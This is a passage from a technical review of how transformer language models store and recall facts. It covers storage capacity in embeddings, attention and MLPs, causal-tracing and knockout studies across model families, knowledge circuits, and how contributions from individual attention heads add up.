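Σ_s u_s (e_s · e_x)^k

Raising overlaps to the power k suppresses interference. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.008, while the subject's overlap with itself stays at 1. Higher powers need more neurons. An MLP with m neurons and 2md parameters can store about m × d pairs, again up to logarithmic factors.

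When Nichani and colleagues trained single matrices and MLPs to at least 99% accuracy, the number of pairs a network could store grew almost in proportion to its number of parameters, as the theory predicts.

### Two designs for recalling the same facts

Recall in a transformer is harder because the model has to find the subject and relation in the prompt and combine them. Nichani and colleagues tested this with S subjects and R relations, which give S × R facts. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation among meaningless tokens and ends with a special marker. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

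They designed two versions of a one-layer transformer that answer every prompt correctly. Let H be the number of heads, d_h the dimension of each head, and C(a) the number of facts whose answer is a. The designs work under the following conditions, up to logarithmic factors:

| | Facts in the OV matrices | Facts in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the hidden state | d ≥ max(R, D) | d can be very small |
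| Combined dimension of the heads | H d_h ≥ S + R | H d_h ≥ S + R |
| Size of the MLP | No MLP needed | md ≥ SR and m ≥ the largest C(a) |

In both designs, each head attends only to its own group of subjects and relations and ignores the meaningless tokens. The heads need a combined dimension of at least S + R for this, even when they store no facts.

In the attention design, the OV matrix maps each subject to the sum of its answers, and each relation to the sum of its possible answers. For example, the Eiffel Tower would add to the scores of France, Paris and iron, and "country" would add to the scores of France, Italy, Japan and every other country. France scores highest because only it gets a contribution from both.

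In the MLP design, the heads copy the two vectors unchanged to the end of the prompt. The MLP receives their sum, e_Tower + e_country, and maps it to France.

The attention design works only if no two relations share an answer. If "born in" and "lives in" both had countries as answers, a person's two countries would each get a contribution from the person and from the relation, and the model couldn't distinguish between them. The design also becomes inefficient when a relation has many answers. A one-to-one relation with 4,096 subjects has D = 4,096, so the hidden state would need thousands of dimensions. A different attention design might store such facts more efficiently.

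Nichani and colleagues tested whether trained models can also store facts in either place. They trained one-layer transformers on the same 1,024 facts, covering 32 subjects and 32 relations with eight possible answers per relation, while varying the numbers of attention and MLP parameters. Models with fewer MLP parameters still reached nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention parameters, and the reverse was also true. But attention could not shrink below a certain size, as the condition H d_h ≥ S + R predicts. In a separate experiment with larger sets of facts, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameters, whatever its shape.

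These results show that neither attention nor the MLP has a decisive advantage in capacity, at least in a small model. But the theory covers only one layer and uses fixed random embeddings, which can't store any facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that with learned embeddings, the dimension needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of subjects.

### MLPs built from a list of facts

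Trained MLPs store far more facts than Nichani and colleagues' proof guarantees. In theory, storing F facts with F possible answers takes about F log F parameters, if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Their guarantee requires F log¹² F parameters, which is at least ten billion times as many for 4,096 facts.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* removes this gap by using an encoder to turn each subject's vector into a short code for the answer, and a decoder to expand the code into a full vector of d numbers. For each number in the code, the encoder needs about as many adjustable weights as there are subjects, because each subject adds one equation that the weights have to satisfy. Without the code, the MLP would have to produce all d numbers directly, which would take about dF weights. The code only has to distinguish the answers from one another, so its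 length can grow as slowly as log F, which brings the total to about F log F weights.

In experiments, these MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than MLPs built with Nichani and colleagues' method. Ordinarily trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer still, so they can probably hold more facts than the capacity of hand-built designs suggests.

Capacity is evidence against the version of the MLP view in which individual neurons hold individual facts, because an efficient MLP has to spread its facts across shared neurons. Garcia and colleagues point out that models that assign facts to individual neurons don't reach the best possible storage rate. In a standard MLP with d = 4,096, a neuron has 8,192 weights, but choosing one of 4,096 answers takes only 12 bits of information. Using perpendicular vectors also takes many neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*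 (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a simple design that needs three neurons for every possible combination of subject and answer, or about 50 million neurons for 4,096 subjects and 4,096 answers.

A transformer must also be able to use the MLP. The MLP swap described earlier relied on a transformer with no residual connections and frozen attention matrices. The MLP also shared its embeddings with the rest of the model, and the normalisation step before it stayed fixed during training. Dugan and colleagues expect that future work can relax these constraints. They chose to freeze the attention matrices, which suggests that a transformer with ordinary attention might have learned some of the facts in those matrices, even with a suitable MLP available.

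They also found a tradeoff between how many facts an MLP can store and how many the transformer can retrieve. Answer vectors that point in similar directions are hard to tell apart, so an MLP needs more parameters to store them. Rescaling the vectors to spread them out made some constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller. But these MLPs were more sensitive to small changes in the input, and transformers had more trouble using them. Garcia and colleagues later proved that a whole transformer block can store facts at the best possible rate, as long as the noise from attention stays within bounds.

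### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people to measure how much trained models can store. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and a program chose the other details and the person's pronoun at random. There are about 212 trillion possible combinations, so each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information.

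The researchers then calculated how many bits a model had learned per parameter:

bits per parameter = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The model's average loss is p₁ on a person's name and p₂ on their details. If the model gives every combination of details equal probability, p₂ equals the natural logarithm of S₀ and the second term is zero. If it predicts the correct details with certainty, p₂ is zero and the second term counts the full 47.6 bits per person.

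GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times during training. No model exceeded 2.3. With only 100 exposures, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, a model that saw the useful facts 100 times stored about one-twentieth as much of that information as it did without the useless text.

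Models without MLP layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, although making them smaller had almost no effect. MLPs may therefore help a model learn facts from fewer exposures, but a model can store facts without them.

The input embeddings are unlikely to have stored the facts in this experiment. Each person's name has three parts, chosen from 400, 400 and 1,000 options. With 10 million people, even a part chosen from 1,000 options would appear in about 10,000 names, so its embedding couldn't hold the birth dates of everyone who shared it. Most of the facts must therefore have been in the attention weights.

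Later estimates of capacity vary widely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. The studies used different data, training times and ways of measuring memorisation, so no single figure applies to every transformer. They mostly agree, however, that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

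This seems to hold for real facts too. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models up to 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to obscure. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size.

Some of these models use a mixture of experts, which replaces a single MLP with many alternatives and uses only a few of them for each token. Among these mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for a given token (R² = 0.41). Since the inactive parameters belong mostly to the alternative MLPs, this fits the view that MLPs store facts. But the result is only a correlation, and it provides little evidence about what the attention layers store.

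### Memorising random sequences

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (November 2026) measures capacity and tests where the information is stored. The researchers trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. One-layer models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter, and 12-layer models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

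Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. The one-layer models learned the new set and forgot the old one. The researchers then put the MLP weights from before the switch into the final model and kept its new attention weights. Without further training, this combination predicted the old sequences better than chance, so the old MLP weights held information about them.

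Attention appeared to supply the MLP with information about which sequence was being processed. A linear classifier could identify a new sequence from the attention output more than 80% of the time, even early in training, but from the MLP output less than half the time. Models without working attention failed to learn the sequences at all. Making the MLP narrower than the hidden state also hurt performance considerably, while making it wider brought little benefit.

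This is evidence for storage in MLPs, but the task favours them. Every sequence is built from the same two tokens, so the embedding table has no row for an individual sequence. Attention also has to gather evidence from many positions to identify the sequence, whereas a fact about the Eiffel Tower depends on a short name. Better-than-chance recall is also a weaker result than Dugan and colleagues' almost complete swap, and it does not show how much the old attention weights had contributed.

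### Adding a lookup table to a language model

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave a language model a separate place to store information about short phrases. Their module, Engram, looks up the last two and the last three tokens at each position in large tables of learned vectors. Unlike an ordinary embedding table, Engram can have a row for a whole name such as "Eiffel Tower", or for its last three tokens if the name is longer. There are too many possible phrases to give each its own row, so a hash function assigns them to rows, and different phrases sometimes share one. The model uses several hash functions to reduce the resulting errors.

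The module multiplies the retrieved vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the vector matches the current hidden state. It then applies a small further transformation and adds the result to the residual stream. The main model does this at layers 2 and 15.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary mixture of experts, and the other had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table scored 60.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the ordinary model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 50.7 compared with 48.8. On PopQA, which asks about individual people, places and works, it scored only 0.2 points higher. Smaller models performed best when the table made up about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token.

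When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

However, the table also helps the model recognise names, so another possible explanation is that, without it, the model fails to recognise a person whose facts are stored in its MLPs. By one measure of similarity, the hidden states at layer 5 were most like those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model, probably because the early layers no longer had to assemble names from their tokens. Cheng and colleagues caution that switching off a component the model relied on in training can introduce other errors. The experiment shows that a large language model can make heavy use of a lookup table, but not that ordinary transformers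 use their input embeddings in this way.

### A worked count

We can compare the capacity of all three locations using a single set of facts. Suppose there are 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, and each relation gives every subject a different answer from a list of 4,096. The first subject has 4,096 possible answers, the next has 4,095, and so on, so one relation contains log₂(4,096!) ≈ 43,250 bits of information. All 16 contain about 692,000 bits, or 10.6 bits per fact.

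With d = 128, the embedding table has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 entries for the subjects. About 1.3 bits per entry would therefore be enough. With the parameter counts given earlier for a standard layer (4d² for attention and 8d² for the MLP), each part would need the following number of bits per parameter to store all the facts by itself:

| Part | d = 128 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject embeddings | 1.3 | 0.33 |
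| One MLP | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| One attention layer | 10.6 | 0.66 |

At 128 dimensions, only the embedding table could hold all the facts at less than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. This may partly explain why Ravfogel and colleagues' models needed only 128 dimensions with learned embeddings but at least 512 with frozen ones. The difference comes from the MLP's small size, not from anything special about embeddings. At 2 bits per parameter, an MLP with about 1,350 neurons instead of the standard 512 could hold all the facts at 128 dimensions. At 512 dimensions, all three parts have enough room.

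Large models have far more space. GPT-2 XL has hidden states of 1,600 dimensions, which gives its embedding table about 80 million parameters, its attention layers 490 million and its MLPs 980 million. At 2 bits per parameter, even the embedding table could hold about 13 million facts of 12 bits each, so it is limited less by its size than by having no rows for longer names. Capacity doesn't rule out any of the three locations, so only evidence from trained models can show which of them a model uses.

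## What interventions show about the components a fact needs

Researchers who disable or restore parts of trained models disagree about whether MLPs or attention matter more, and whether a fact is stored in one component or along a path through many.

### MLPs and attention in different model families

Most of the early experiments used GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe et al., 2025) extended these experiments to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further. The researchers tested each model on 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

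The first experiment used causal tracing at the subject's last token, restoring the output of either attention or the MLP. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLPs had large effects, as earlier work had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, the large effects came from early attention layers instead.

A second test, called severing, pointed the other way. As Meng and colleagues had done, the researchers restored the subject's hidden state while holding attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values, and measured how much of the restoration's effect disappeared. They tested the layer of each kind where the effects were most concentrated:

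| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs matter much more than attention in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's importance, because information that can't pass through one attention layer may pass through another.

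They therefore ran a knockout test, setting five consecutive attention or MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token. They counted words related to the subject among the 50 highest-ranked tokens, much as Geva and colleagues had done. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the count fell sharply when they zeroed early MLP outputs. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention outputs also caused a large drop. They conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than MLPs do in Qwen-based models.

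That conclusion depends on trusting the knockout test more than the severing test. And the knockout test measures how many related words the model produces, not whether it still gives the right answer.

The difference between the model families remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing on 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. This suggests that early attention in the Qwen models does more than assemble names from their tokens. They also compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the difference. For example, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B have MLPs of similar width and the same type of attention, yet their results differ.

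Results also varied within model families. Early attention had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it caused a large drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. One of the larger DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results, but the DeepSeek models generally resembled the Qwen or LLaMA models they came from, so the pattern probably arises in the original training.

Later evidence favours MLPs more strongly. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, set the MLP outputs to zero in a sliding window of layers and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The most important window covered layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen. They also found that MLPs affected factual words more than attention did.

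However, the same layers often had unusually large effects on hallucinated words. A large drop therefore shows that a prediction depends on these MLPs, but not that they store a true fact.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. To write an answer, it starts with a row of masks and replaces them over several steps. Its attention works in both directions, so the hidden state at "Tower" can include information from the words that follow.

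*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two masked diffusion models with standard ones, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's training started from Qwen's weights. In all four models, causal tracing found the main effect in the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Qwen and Dream also showed a smaller effect from early attention.

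This partly supports Choe and colleagues. Early attention does seem to matter more in Qwen than in LLaMA, but here it matters less than the MLPs.

The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Some of this could reflect their lower confidence, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. As a check, they set the MLP outputs to zero in windows of ten layers in the diffusion models. The layers that mattered most were nearly the same as in causal tracing.

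Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined LLaDA-8B in more detail. Instead of adding noise to the subject, they hid it behind masks, a kind of damage the model knows from training. They then restored clean activations at the subject's tokens and calculated

recovery = (P_restored − P_masked) / (P_clean − P_masked)

where P is the probability of the right answer. A value of 1 means that the restored activations bring back all of the lost probability.

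| Restored at the subject | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

To find out what attention in layer 0 does, the researchers restricted which tokens the subject could attend to. The layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject could attend only to the words that express the relation, compared with 21% when it could attend only to its own tokens. The layer therefore mainly brings information about the relation into the subject's hidden state, and the early MLPs use the combination to look up the fact. When the researchers showed the model the answer and hid the subject, the same process occurred at the answer's tokens.

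A GPT-style model can't do this when the relation follows the subject, because its tokens can't attend to later ones. The results for LLaDA may not apply to standard models for this reason.

### Why shares per component mislead

The shares of the recovery attributed to attention and the MLPs depend on which is restored first, so the figures don't show that about a quarter of the fact is in attention and three quarters in the MLPs. Restoring attention first recovers 0.238, and restoring the MLPs then adds 0.943 − 0.238 = 0.705. Restoring the MLPs first recovers 0.781, and restoring attention then adds only 0.943 − 0.781 = 0.162. Attention therefore accounts for 25% of the total recovery if it is restored first and 17% if it is restored last.

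Neither figure measures attention's effect alone. The clean MLP outputs come from a run in which attention had already supplied the relation, so the 0.781 includes attention's effect. Restoring only attention still lets the MLPs process the improved hidden state, so the 0.238 includes some of the MLPs' effect. If attention in layer 0 supplies the relation, it contributes part of the question rather than the stored answer.

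Adding up the effects of single components can also greatly underestimate their combined effect. No MLP layer in LLaDA had an effect above about 0.03 when tested alone, so the effects of eight layers would add up to at most about 0.24, but together the eight layers recovered 0.781.

The total can also be far above 1. Guo and colleagues found that restoring the subject's hidden states in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.946, and restoring them in layers 18 to 25 recovered 1.012. If these figures were shares of the fact, each range of layers would store roughly all of it.

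To see how the two groups of layers are related, the researchers restored one while holding the other at its masked values. The early layers recovered only 0.019 with the late layers held, but the late layers still recovered 1.012 with the early layers held. So the late layers pass on what the early layers produce, and each group seems sufficient because both lie on the same path.

### Rewording a fact moves the traced layer

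The layer that causal tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. In July 2026, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, demonstrated this in GPT-2 XL with a tool for inspecting and editing language models. They used three prompts that the model completes with "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
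| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For the Space Needle and Seattle, the result was layer 18 with one wording of the prompt and layer 14 with two others. In the two prompts that ended with "in downtown", "Seattle" was among the ten highest-ranked tokens by layer 3. It did not appear that early in the third prompt, which mentioned "the downtown district" at the start. Benz and colleagues suspect that early layers had simply matched "downtown" with "Seattle".

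They describe these examples as exploratory, and a handful of prompts can't show how common the problem is. The traces also tended to fall in the same general region, layers 12 to 20, in the middle part of a 48-layer model. This is compatible with the claim that middle layers matter for recall, but harder to reconcile with the idea that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer. If the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris were in layer 16 alone, changing a few surrounding words should not move the peak by four layers in either direction.

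The wording may also change the model's task. "In the city of" should be followed by a city, while "in the middle of" could be followed by a park or a square. The peak may therefore show where the model combines the subject with other clues rather than where it stores the fact.

### Knowledge circuits

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the connections a model needs to recall a fact, rather than a single location. It represents GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each edge carries one component's contribution to the input of a later one. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an early head can have a direct edge to a much later MLP.

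The researchers went through the edges in order and set each one's contribution to zero. For each edge e, they calculated

S(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e)

If S(e) was below a chosen threshold, they deleted the edge permanently and moved on. The edges that remained formed the circuit.

They built a circuit for each of 14 relations, including some about grammar, common sense and social bias, and ran it without the rest of the model. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. The test used both the facts from which they had built the circuit and new ones:

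| Relation | Original facts, full model | Original facts, circuit | New facts, full model | New facts, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country to capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits contained less than 10% of the model's edges, while random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts. So a small part of the model can account for much of its factual recall.

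Surprisingly, some circuits did better than the full model on new facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had added noise. But the scoring may also favour circuits that promote the right kind of answer. A circuit that promotes the names of common languages will often place the right one in the top ten, even if it stores little information about the country.

The circuit for "The official language of France is" shows how attention and MLPs work together. One head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and promotes related words. Another head in the same layer moves information from "France" to the end of the prompt, and its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these contributions, and "French" then ranks first. Heads in layers 18 and 20 raise its probability further.

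The example supports parts of both the MLP view and the attention view, although the head that supplies "French" may only be reading out what earlier layers wrote.

In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, these contributions came from many layers, and the answer rose gradually in the ranking. In TinyLLaMA, a small model with a different design, the answer rose sharply within a few layers. How widely recall is spread across layers therefore varies between models.

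The search method can also miss alternative routes to the same answer. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, deleting the first one tested does no harm, so the procedure removes it and then has to keep the other. The finished circuit therefore shows that a set of connections can produce the answer, but not that the model has no other way to do so.

### The layers a subject needs

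In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues searched for these other routes by asking which layers must process the subject's tokens before the model can answer correctly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts with single-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

One example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model completes with "German". The search for the layers the model needs to produce this answer has two steps.

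1. Locking finds where the path can end. The researchers take the subject's hidden states after some layer and copy them into every later layer, so that the subject's tokens receive no further processing. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the endpoint.
2. Isolation finds which earlier layers the model can skip. The researchers run a second prompt about someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. They send Merkel's embedding directly to a chosen layer and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers for this fact.

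The search starts at the embedding and skips as many layers as possible. It repeats this from each layer it reaches until the subject's hidden state is sufficient. In an illustration of the method, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 gives the wrong answer, but jumping to layer 4 works. The next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8.

On average, the endpoint was layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen. The mean path length, which counts the embedding as a step, was 5.91 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, so the subject needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. This is similar to the result for athletes in Pythia, where the sport emerged over several early MLP layers.

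In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer before the endpoint, compared with only 33.1% in Llama. The evidence that recall takes several steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it jumps between distant layers.

Even when the endpoint is early, later layers may hold some of the information the model needs, because locking affects only the subject's tokens, and later heads and MLPs still process the end of the prompt. For example, if the subject's hidden state contained only "Germany", a later head could supply the link to "German".

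The final state at the subject was also often not enough on its own. When the researchers gave it to the later layers but used the other subject's activations in all earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens must also have used the subject's states from earlier layers.

The researchers also tested whether the model first has to identify the subject. They inserted the subject's hidden states into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out the full name. The model did so at some point along the path for only 12.9% of subjects in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. It may therefore retrieve an attribute without first forming a complete representation of the name, although the method could fail to detect one.

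### Alternative paths to the same answer

To look for backup paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the original endpoint. They found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, with a mean length of 9.47 in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen. They also used deeper layers, ending on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen.

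Combining the beginning of an original path with the end of its alternative produced at least one working hybrid for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The early and late layers of a path are therefore partly interchangeable, and one layer on the original path sometimes does what several layers do on the alternative.

Like backup heads, these alternative paths can make up for a layer that an experimenter disables, which hides the layer's role in normal recall. But finding two paths doesn't show that the model stores the fact twice. Each path consists of whole layers, with both attention and MLPs, and some of these layers may only convert information into a form that later components can use. Some answers may also be easy to guess from a name, in which case many combinations of layers might produce them.

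The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. The activations for the other subject carry misleading information, which could force the model to produce the answer earlier. The researchers therefore ran a version that gave the skipped layers the subject's own most recent state on the path. The mean path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in Llama and layer 20.87 in Qwen.

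Hochman and colleagues note that their greedy search takes the longest skip available at each step and doesn't test every combination of layers, so it probably misses many valid paths. They therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on redundancy. They also don't know whether models use the deeper paths in ordinary recall. These paths appear when an experimenter replaces the usual activations, and they may be "degenerate remnants of the training process."

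## How one fact is spread across many attention heads

Hochman and colleagues traced paths through whole layers, each with dozens of heads. Chughtai and colleagues examined what individual heads add to the answer. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. In their account, several kinds of component together produce the answer "Italy", rather than any one head. Each kind modestly raises the score of "Italy" along with the scores of many wrong answers, and "Italy" scores highest because all of them raise it.

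They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions: several components independently raise the score of the right answer, these components differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum favours the right answer even where a single component does not. Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and "false" always scores 1.5. For the number 4, "true" scores 1, so the network answers "false". For 6, "true" scores 2, so the network answers "true", although neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

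### Splitting a head's output by source token

Splitting direct logit attribution by source token gives one term for each position that a head attends to. Leaving out normalisation, the head's contribution to the logit of token v is

Σ_j A_j (u_v · W_O W_V x_j)

where x_j is the hidden state at position j, A_j is the attention that the last position pays to it, and u_v is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Adding up the terms for "The Colosseum" gives the subject's share, and adding up those for "is in the country of" gives the relation's share.

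For each head, Chughtai and colleagues averaged the subject's share and the relation's share of the right answer's score over all prompts with the same relation. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, as a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's, and as mixed otherwise. The same three kinds appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

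A subject head attends mainly to the subject and raises the scores of its attributes, regardless of which attribute the prompt is about. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball" considerably. This helps explain why "Rome" ranks third among the model's predictions for the Colosseum's country.

A relation head raises the scores of many answers of the right type. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the strongest relation head raises "territory", "countries" and "country" most, then "England", and "France" ranks eleventh. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between athletes, the model named the right sport about as well as before. Swapping them between landmarks slightly reduced the right country's lead, so some information about the subject may reach these heads.

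Mixed heads use both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. Information from the subject's tokens raises the score of the right answer more than the scores of other answers of its type, and information from the relation's tokens raises the scores of many answers of that type.

The MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of answers of the right type. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output most favours tokens that begin the names of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia. "France" is not in the top fifty. These MLP outputs are separate from the ones that enrich the subject at its last token.

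This differs from the three-stage account of Geva and colleagues, in which late heads select the attribute that fits the relation. Most subject heads in Pythia 2.8B don't select attributes. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful that attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for something they supply, all of them for facts about countries. Instead, the model selects the attribute mostly by adding up the support for each candidate. The subject supports both "Rome" and "Italy", but only "Italy" also gets support from the words "country of". The attention layer that Nichani and colleagues designed by hand works the same way.

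### Two heads and the Colosseum

Two mixed heads show how the contributions combine. One is head 8 in layer 26, or L26H8, and the other is head 22 in layer 23, or L23H22. On the Colosseum prompt, they make these contributions:

| Head | Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H8 | Rome | 1.110 | 0.095 | 1.206 |
| L26H8 | Italy | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 |
| L23H22 | Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |
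| L23H22 | Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |

Head L26H8 adds 0.134 more to "Rome" than to "Italy", while head L23H22 adds 0.319 more to "Italy". Together they add 2.329 to "Italy" and 2.144 to "Rome", so the correct answer, "Italy", leads by 0.185.

That lead is small, because a difference of 0.185 in the softmax makes "Italy" only about 1.2 times as likely as "Rome". The relation heads and final MLPs can widen the gap because they raise the logits of countries more than those of cities. If they added 2 to every country and nothing to any city (an invented figure), "Italy" would become about nine times as likely as "Rome". But they would do little to separate Italy from Albania, which ranks second in the full model. The model needs the heads that read the subject to separate those two countries.

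The sums assume that "Italy" and "Rome" each refer to the same token in both heads' lists. Pythia's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and the published list does not distinguish them. For the Eiffel Tower, "French" appears twice in each head's list with different scores, so a reader can't tell which entries to add.

The heads that help vary by landmark. For the Taj Mahal, L23H22 adds 1.106 to "India" and 0.907 to "Pakistan". L26H8 contributes almost nothing useful, since its top token is "Paris" with a score of 0.208. On a wider set of prompts, L26H8 mostly raises words connected with Europe and Latin America, which may be why it doesn't help with India.

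L26H8 also shows that the categories are fuzzy. On the Colosseum prompt, the subject contributes about nine times as much as the relation to the head's score for "Italy". On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the ratio for "France" is about 21, which would make L26H8 a subject head. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, especially for mixed heads.

### How much each kind of component contributes

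Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed. Chughtai and colleagues also split the correct answer's logit by component type, leaving out several components that lowered it. Subject heads contributed 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%.

These shares do not measure where the model stores the fact, because a component can contribute a lot to an answer without containing anything about the fact. Relation heads and final MLPs supply more than half of the logit, but they depend little on the subject. They would raise "Italy" almost as much if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower.

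The researchers then deleted each kind of component's direct contribution to the logits. Later layers still received its normal output, so they could not react to the loss. The table gives the increase in the model's loss on the right answer for four of the relations:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
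| Athlete to sport | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Country to capital | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Food to main nutrient | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

On the country prompts, the typical probability of the right country was about 60% (a loss of 0.51). It fell to about 17% without the subject heads' contribution, and to less than 2% without the relation heads' contribution. The relative importance of the two kinds of head differs widely between relations. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, probably because mixed heads supply most of the information about the athlete. Seven of the ten strongest heads for that relation are mixed.

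These findings all come from a small set of prompts about very common kinds of answer. The researchers excluded facts where the model could copy the answer from the subject's name, such as the Sydney Opera House being in Sydney, and they don't claim to have found every mechanism.

### What changes in a larger model

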